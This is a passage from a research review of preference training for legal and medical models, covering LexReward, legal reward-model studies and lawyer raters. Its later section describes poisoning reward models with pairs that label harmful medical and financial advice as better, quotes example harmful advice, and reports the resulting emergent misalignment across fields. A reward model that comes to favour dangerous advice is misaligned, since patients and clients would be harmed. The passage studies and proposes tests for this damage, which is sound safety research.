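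| Version | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Untrained, with a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
| Score, 6,000 pairs | 68.4% | 73.0% |
| Score, 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Written verdict, 6,000 pairs | 76.2% | 63.8% |
| Written verdict, 39,000 pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |

The results depend heavily on the starting model. Training to score answers improved the older Qwen2.5 by about seven points but made Qwen3 worse. A reward model built on the same Qwen3 from general preferences did better, at 78.1%. One possible reason is that pairing the best answer with the worst leaves few close comparisons to learn from. For Qwen3, supplying a reference answer worked better than any of the training.

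### LexReward's three dimensions

Cai and colleagues suspected that a single score hides too much, since an answer can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning or cite the wrong law in fluent prose. Legal experts helped them divide answer quality into three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Legal vocabulary, subjective words, links between sentences, sentence length, typical phrases | Formulas that compare the answer with real Chinese judgments |
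| Element | Parties, facts, statutes and the decision | An AI judge gives four scores from 0 to 1, without seeing a reference answer |
| Chain | Order, completeness, correctness and lack of repetition in the reasoning | Fixed rules if the task prescribes the steps, otherwise an AI judge |

To make preference pairs, the team had five small open models answer each question and scored the answers on one dimension. If the scores were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the pairs could include 0.9 against 0.8, 0.8 against 0.5, and 0.5 against 0.1. This gave the reward model both close and easy comparisons to train on. If all five answers had the same score, the team dropped the question.

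The team used the pairs to train one set of models with direct preference optimization (DPO). It also used them to train a reward model for each dimension, called LexRM, which then scored new answers during GRPO. LexRM needs no reference answer, and it can separate answers that would tie under the original rubric and so give GRPO no training signal.

### A well-written answer with the wrong statute

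The style reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R_{\text{Style}}(y) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\frac{d_k(y)}{s_k}$$

where $d_k(y)$ is the answer's distance from real judgments on measure $k$, and $s_k$ is the average distance of 986 real court documents. A typical real document therefore scores about −1, and higher is better.

Suppose a model has to explain which crime the man with the unlicensed clinic committed. The correct provision is Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which covers practising medicine illegally. One answer, polished and written in the language of a court, wrongly cites Article 335, which covers medical staff whose gross negligence kills or seriously harms a patient. A second answer cites Article 336 in short, plain sentences. The distances below are invented, but the last step of each calculation uses LexReward's formula.

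| Measure, as a multiple of the typical distance | Polished, wrong statute | Plain, right statute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal vocabulary | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Subjective words | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Links between sentences | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Sentence length | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Typical phrases | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| **Style reward** | **−0.88** | **−1.64** |

Sentence length is one reason the plain answer loses. Sentences in the reference judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. If the plain answer's sentences average 20 characters, with a standard deviation of 5, its distance is $\sqrt{44.7^2 + 40.3^2} \approx 60$, or 2.3 times the typical 26. Changing 335 to 336 in the polished answer would barely affect its score, because none of the five measures tests whether the law applies.

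The Element dimension should catch the error through its score for statutes. If the AI judge gives the polished answer 0.9 for parties, 0.9 for facts, 0.1 for statutes and 0.3 for the decision, the average is 0.55. The plain answer might get 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, for an average of 0.78. But the AI judge must identify the correct law without a reference answer. It is instructed to check accuracy, but also to give the highest statute scores to answers that name the law, the article and its content. A confident, detailed citation of Article 335 could mislead it, much as dense citations misled the AI judges of financial answers.

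An experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that the statute score helps in finding the right articles. The F1 score for this task was 0.66 when answers were selected only by how well they identified the parties. Selecting by the statute score raised it to 0.80.

However, Cai and colleagues trained a separate model for each dimension and tested each only on its own dimension. Nothing in the style model's training penalizes citing the wrong statute, and they did not measure whether its legal accuracy suffered. When they combined the three reward models into one, accuracy on style fell from 81.75% to 69.75%. A law firm could avoid rewarding well-styled answers that cite the wrong statute by checking citations first and giving style points only to answers that pass.

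### What LexReward's training achieved

All the trained models started from Qwen3-8B. The style test runs from 0 to 10, and the other two from 0 to 100.

| Training | Style | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| DPO | 5.21 | 58.13 | 54.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a fixed rule | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| SFT, then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

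GRPO with LexRM did best on every dimension, but its improvement over the fixed rule, which rewards correct final answers, was large only on legal elements. Within that dimension, it was better at predicting charges and sentences and at financial calculations, while the fixed rule was slightly better at finding the right statute. The gain in style is partly circular, because half of the style test compares the text with real court documents, as the reward does.

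DPO improved the original model less than SFT did. This is weak evidence about using DPO after SFT, as in the clinical text study, because Cai and colleagues applied DPO directly to the original model. They also used a very low learning rate, which may have kept the model from changing much.

LexRM's advantage over a general reward model is less clear. Cai and colleagues used several reward models to choose among the five small models' answers. On legal elements, LexRM averaged 66.32, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on general preferences, averaged 68.04. Skywork did better at sentence prediction and case analysis, but LexRM found the right statute slightly more often. LexRM also led by about three points on style and 0.3 on reasoning. LexRM was trained on far less data, with 2,244 pairs for legal elements, so carefully built legal pairs may still be an efficient choice.

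### From Chinese law to common law

LexReward's style measurements describe Chinese court documents, so they cannot be used for another legal system. Its Element dimension would also need changes because it scores statutes but not precedents. In England or the United States, an answer can quote a real case correctly and still be wrong because a higher court has overruled that case or its facts differ in an important way. Cai and colleagues did not test their method outside Chinese law.

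Giving an AI judge expert guidance also seems to help in grading US law exams. Nagl reports a study of four law-school exams in which GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.66 to 0.80. With the professor's rubric, the correlations rose to between 0.78 and 0.93.

For reward models, the closest common-law study is by Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Four models answered them using supplied passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. An AI judge's labels produced 1,220 preference pairs that favored well-supported answers, or a refusal when the passages were insufficient. (Confusingly, this benchmark is also called LegalRewardBench.)

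Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these pairs raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%, while general pairs of the same kind raised it to 67.6%. The legal pairs helped less because good refusals averaged 12 tokens and the unsupported answers ranked below them averaged 104, so the model could learn to prefer short text. After the team rewrote answers to similar lengths, the legal pairs raised accuracy to 81.8%, and legal and general pairs together raised it to 84.9%. The test answers were rewritten in the same way, so some of this gain may come from the model recognizing patterns in the rewriting.

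Franzone and colleagues then tested the trained model on US law. Its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about state housing statutes, but only from 56.4% to 60.7% on 117 bar exam questions, a gain within the margin of error. Two newer models improved by less than three points on either test. Apparently, a reward model's ability to check an answer against a supplied text can transfer to another jurisdiction, but its ability to weigh competing legal arguments transfers less well. Both jurisdictions are English-speaking common-law systems, so moving from Chinese law would be a bigger step.

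The study also isolates the effect of training on rejected answers, which the clinical text study could not do. On identical data, DPO raised accuracy on the rewritten legal pairs by 35.3 points, compared with 1.9 for SFT on the chosen answers alone. But the test measures which of two answers the model assigns a higher probability, which is exactly what DPO trains. Franzone and colleagues did not test whether the model wrote better legal answers, and no lawyer checked the labels.

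### Practising lawyers as raters

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative English-language study of lawyers' preferences, though it did not involve training a model. In the study, 51 US attorneys with a median of 10 years' experience reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's work on 30 tasks typical of large commercial firms, such as revising an indemnity clause. The model had written versions for each task at three intended levels of quality. For each task, an attorney either compared the versions in pairs or scored them with an expert-written rubric.

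Comparisons favored the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time. When the team combined the judgments on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for rubric scores. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

The better versions were usually longer, which weakens this apparently strong argument for preference pairs. In a follow-up with the lengths reversed, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance. Some of that association may be legitimate, because a thorough memo needs space for exceptions. But two minutes is too short to look up the authorities in a long document, so a firm that trains on such choices should check citations separately.

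Attorneys agreed with the majority of their colleagues only 66.2% of the time. Agreement was even lower in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), where two law graduates each chose the more persuasive of two arguments for the same side. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance.

Grading is more consistent when the criteria are specific. In *LexRubric* (2026), an AI model graded Chinese legal answers against expert-written rubrics and agreed with legal experts on 79.36% of the criteria (kappa 0.59). Writing such rubrics takes a lot of expert time. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), practising US attorneys spent about four hours per question writing and reviewing the question, answer, sources and rubric. Writing new cases this way also avoids using confidential client files.

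But grading with a rubric can miss the most important error. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge graded three model-written judgments from a professional exam. Although it had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave all three between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them between 8 and 37 and failed them for fundamental errors. Real cases are also harder to grade than exams. In *LegalScope* (2026), automatic scores for answers about real Chinese cases correlated at only 0.31 with the average scores of two practising lawyers, whereas scores on exam questions agreed closely with human reviewers. These results are a reason for caution about both Chinese projects, which rely heavily on exams, predictions of known outcomes and AI judges.

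Developers already train English-language legal models on preferences. SaulLM, a family of open models from 2024, included larger versions trained with DPO, but newer general models are much stronger. The legal publisher Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London built a more recent model, Thomson, from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026, *Thomson*). They added further training on text, two stages of DPO, and reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate citations. The model's average on legal tests rose from 73.3 to 78.4, about level with Claude Opus 4.8.

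Experts also compared Thomson with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic in more than 3,000 conversations, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They preferred Thomson overall, most clearly on legal questions. However, Thomson could search licensed legal databases, while the other systems could search only the open web, so its lead on legal questions may come more from those databases than from preference training.

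## What harmful medical and financial labels do to a reward model

A hospital or bank can download a public reward model and fine-tune it on its own preference pairs. If those pairs favor harmful advice, the model can learn to prefer harmful answers in unrelated fields as well. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, trained two reward models on 1,000 medical or 1,000 financial pairs that always labelled the harmful answer as better. The models then usually preferred harmful answers about law, sport and home safety too.

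Researchers call this kind of spread emergent misalignment. They discovered it in 2025, when language models trained only to write insecure code began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

### The training and test pairs

One of the two reward models is built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. Both come from the series introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated 26 million preference pairs.

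DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the new training pairs. In one medical pair, a two-year-old with a fever has had a first seizure and now seems fine. The sound answer is that a doctor must see the child that day, partly to rule out meningitis. The harmful answer, labelled as better, is that there is usually no need for emergency care. In one financial pair, a new employee owes $11,000 on a credit card at 22% interest and could get an employer match on retirement savings. The harmful answer is to skip the match, on the false claim that a month's interest exceeds a year's match, when the interest is about $200 a month and the match is worth several thousand dollars a year.

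The questions were open-ended and stated no plan or belief, so a model that preferred harmful answers could not simply be preferring agreement with the user. Half the harmful answers recommended a dangerous action and half discouraged a necessary one. The harmful answers were slightly shorter on average than the sound ones, so the models could not have learned just to prefer longer answers.

For the test, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 799 new pairs in eight fields. Using a different writer made it unlikely that the reward models had only learned to recognize DeepSeek's style. But the instructions to the two writers determined which answers counted as harmful, rather than a physician or financial adviser.

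### How far the preference spread

The table shows how often the Llama-based reward model gave the harmful answer the higher score.

| Test field | Before training | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs | After polite medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0% | 99% | 97% | 22% |
| Financial | 0% | 83% | 100% | 3% |
| Legal | 0% | 97% | 100% | 13% |
| Career | 0% | 86% | 98% | 9% |
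| Home safety | 0% | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Relationships | 0% | 55% | 90% | 2% |
| Sports | 0% | 95% | 98% | 10% |
| Technology and security | 0% | 86% | 98% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 9.5% |

Each field has only about 100 pairs, so a result such as 83% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Almost every figure also comes from a single training run. The Qwen-based model behaved similarly. It also started out preferring the harmful answer in 0% of pairs in every field. After medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 90% of financial pairs and 98% of legal pairs. After financial training, it did so in 99% of medical pairs.

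A starting rate of 0% means that the test pairs were easy, so Puri and Prakash's results concern plainly bad advice and don't show what happens to subtler professional judgments. Huang and colleagues found that existing reward models are less reliable than strong general-purpose language models on Chinese legal tasks.

The preference for harmless answers also weakened on questions other than requests for advice. On eight open-ended questions from earlier research, the Llama-based model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training, up from 0.5%. For a question about making a quick buck, the rates were 21% and 68%. For one about historical figures, they were 0% and 3%.

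The last column of the table comes from a control experiment that may be more relevant to ordinary projects. Both answers in each pair were sound, and the politer one was labelled as better. Yet the model went from never preferring harmful medical answers to preferring them 22% of the time, or 40% when the team updated all its parameters instead of a small added set. The politer answers were often vaguer. One about afternoon headaches left out caffeine withdrawal and eye strain, which the rejected answer mentioned. Puri and Prakash suggest that the model may have learned to favour reassurance and hedging, which were also more common in the harmful test answers. A hospital that asks raters to reward a kind tone could cause the same problem even if none of its labels favoured dangerous advice.

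### Language models trained on the same pairs

The team also trained the underlying language models, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the harmful answers from the same pairs or direct preference optimization (DPO) on the full pairs. Language models don't output a reward score, so the team counted how often the harmful answer had the higher average log-probability per token.

| Starting model | Training | Before | After harmful medical pairs | After harmful financial pairs |
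|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| | DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| | Reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | SFT | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| | DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |
| | Reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |

The reward models changed much more than the Qwen language models, none of which came to prefer harmful answers overall. The two SFT versions of the language models did prefer harmful answers on questions about relationships (64% and 71%, up from 39%).

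Part of the gap between reward models and DPO may come from how it was measured. DPO trains a model to raise the harmful answer's probability relative to the starting model, but the test compared only the final probabilities. If the sound answer started out much more probable, DPO could shift the model a long way toward the harmful answer without making it the more probable one. Comparing the answers' log-ratios, which DPO trains, would have been fairer. It is plausible that reward models are more vulnerable, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

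A changed preference also doesn't mean a model will write harmful text. When the team asked the language models the eight open-ended questions, 1.2 to 8% of the SFT models' answers were misaligned, but none of the DPO models' 800 answers were.

### Why the scores reversed

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, the activation $h$ at the last token, and compares it with a fixed list $w$:

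$$r = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\alpha$$

$\alpha$ is the angle between the two lists, and the score is positive when $\alpha$ is less than 90°. The average scores below follow from the lengths and angles that Puri and Prakash report for the Llama-based model.

| Version | Sound answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9°, score +30.1 | 92.8°, score −7.0 |
| Polite medical pairs | 89.9°, score +0.1 | 91.1°, score −2.9 |
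| Harmful medical pairs | 90.0°, score 0.0 | 89.0°, score +2.6 |

Researchers describe two changes. In the first, which they call compression, the activations for sound and harmful answers become much more alike. The angle between them fell from 27.6° to about 4° after either harmful or polite training. The second is a small rotation that leaves harmful answers closer to $w$ than sound ones, and it happened only with harmful labels. Most of the compression had occurred after 10 of the 63 training steps, when the model still preferred harmful answers in only 3 to 8% of pairs.

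The evidence supports one part of this account well. Compression alone does not reverse a preference, since the polite training also produced compression without reversing the preference. A reversal can also happen without compression, because DPO reversed the Llama language model's preferences while moving the two kinds of answer further apart.

The rotation explains less than it seems to. Training barely changed $w$ or the length of the activations, so a smaller angle is nearly equivalent to a higher score. The order of events also follows partly from arithmetic, because the average gap between harmful and sound answers went from −37 to about +3 and had to become small before it could change sign.

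The compression may also have a simpler cause, the reward-centering term used in training. In its usual form, this term adds a penalty equal to the square of the two answers' combined score, multiplied here by 0.01. Two sound answers that each scored 30 would incur a penalty of $0.01 \times 60^2 = 36$, far more than the preference loss of 0.69 on a pair the model scored equally. The penalty could have pushed the scores of sound answers toward zero, and the drop in those scores accounts for most of the shrinkage after polite training. Repeating the experiment without the term would show whether compression is a general effect.

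None of this explains why harmful medical labels change a reward model's financial scores, but similar effects in language models have a better-tested explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found an activation pattern in GPT-4o associated with morally questionable characters. It was more active in every broadly misaligned version they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. If training on wrong advice in one field strengthens such a general pattern, the model's advice in other fields will get worse too. Strengthening and weakening a similar pattern in a reward model would test whether the same explanation applies.

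### Where to test a reward model

A routine check could have missed all of this damage. Developers often hold back some of their labelled pairs and measure how often the reward model's preferences match the labels. If the held-back labels were reversed too, the medical model would have scored about 99%. To detect the damage, developers need labels from an independent source, such as clinicians who had no part in the original labelling.

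Even a sound medical test doesn't measure how the reward model scores financial or legal answers. A hospital's assistant will get questions about insurance, employment and family disputes, so its reward model needs tests in those fields too. About 100 pairs per field would easily reveal damage as large as in this study, but rarer faults, such as the triage assistant's missed emergencies, need larger tests.

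General benchmarks are a weak way to detect this damage. After harmful medical training, the Llama-based model's overall score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, fell only from 83.8 to 78.5. The undamaged Qwen-based model scored 77.9, so a buyer comparing overall scores would have chosen the damaged model. The safety score showed the damage more clearly, falling from 96.3 to 85.3.

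Tests of a reward model should vary the task as well as the field. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained language models on bad answers in medicine, finance and sports, with four tasks in each field: advice, tutoring, critique and summaries. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another field than to another task in the same field. A reward model that passes a test on summaries might therefore reward dangerous advice.

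Testing only outside the labelled field would also be a mistake. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for an answer formatted like code. The harmless data had hidden the misalignment except in contexts that resembled the bad examples. Those experiments used supervised fine-tuning on language models, but a reward model trained on medical data with a few harmful labels could plausibly behave the same way.

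Nobody has yet shown that one of Puri and Prakash's damaged reward models would corrupt a language model trained against it. A developer can test this cheaply by having the reward model pick the best of several answers to each question and asking professionals to review its choices.

### Uniform bad labels and scattered mistakes

Real raters do not prefer the harmful answer every time. Suppose one answer in each pair is clearly better and a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random. The Bradley–Terry model then fits best when the better answer leads by

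$$r_w - r_l = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The better answer's lead in reward is 2.2 when 10% of labels are reversed and 0.85 when 30% are. The lead falls to zero at 50%, and the worse answer scores higher only above that point. Scattered mistakes therefore weaken the model's preference for the better answer, whereas the labels in Puri and Prakash's study train it to prefer the worse one.

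Experiments on general chat data gave similar results. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0 and 50% of the labels used to train two small reward models. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones reduced accuracy on a standard test from 84.3% to 80.4%.

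Real labeling errors are unevenly distributed. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the models lost almost all of the signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Raters are also most likely to disagree on close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Wu's data set are wrong, so even the unaltered version probably contained many errors.

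Clinicians' errors can also be systematic. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 blinded comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who had also rated the answers' safety and accuracy. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their choices than safety and accuracy did. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS, received failing ratings for harmlessness 18% of the time, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3, which ranked second to last in preference. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these rates are not a fair safety ranking, but the results show that even experts can prefer an unsafe answer when it is well presented.

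Errors can also be fully uniform. Everyone may follow the same bad instruction, such as the ban on rare diagnoses that the dermatologist in China described, or software may record choices backwards. Raters may not notice reversed choices. Wu secretly swapped some of the choices of 50 participants and asked them to explain "their" preference, and they detected only 9% of the swaps. Wu also cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used data set. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples.

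### Smaller shares of bad labels

There seems to be no published study of a medical or financial reward model trained with only a small share of harmful labels. Puri and Prakash tried one larger set of 1,500 pairs, but they did not try mixing harmful labels with harmless ones.

The closest experiment on health preferences is by Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*. They trained a small language model to write rules for choosing which mothers in a health program should get a call from a health worker. An AI judge supplied 9,500 preference pairs, and the team reversed 30% of them. With ordinary DPO, the rules' average score against human-designed goals rose from 5,465 to 5,707, while their win rate with an AI judge fell from 15.4% to 13.8%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that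 the extra noise may have prevented overfitting. The labels concerned scheduling priorities, so we can infer little from the result about dangerous medical advice.

Studies of SFT offer more direct but still incomplete evidence. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples that mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice. Their tests found mild misalignment when 25% of the advice was wrong. At 5%, the tests found none, but the activation pattern linked to bad characters had already increased. Monitoring a model's activations might therefore give developers an earlier warning than testing its answers.

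In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) varied the share of correct health, finance and legal examples from 10 to 90%. They report in the abstract that 10 to 25% incorrect data severely harmed performance but call the effect insignificant in the results section, so the study can't support a safe limit on incorrect data.

There may be no single limit on how many bad labels a reward model can tolerate. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the harmful examples produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another 5% produced 20%. A useful experiment on reward models would therefore vary the kind of bad labels as well as the number. It could replace 1, 5, 10 and 25% of a sound medical data set with randomly reversed labels, clinicians' actual mistakes or the most dangerous answers, and test every version in all eight fields.
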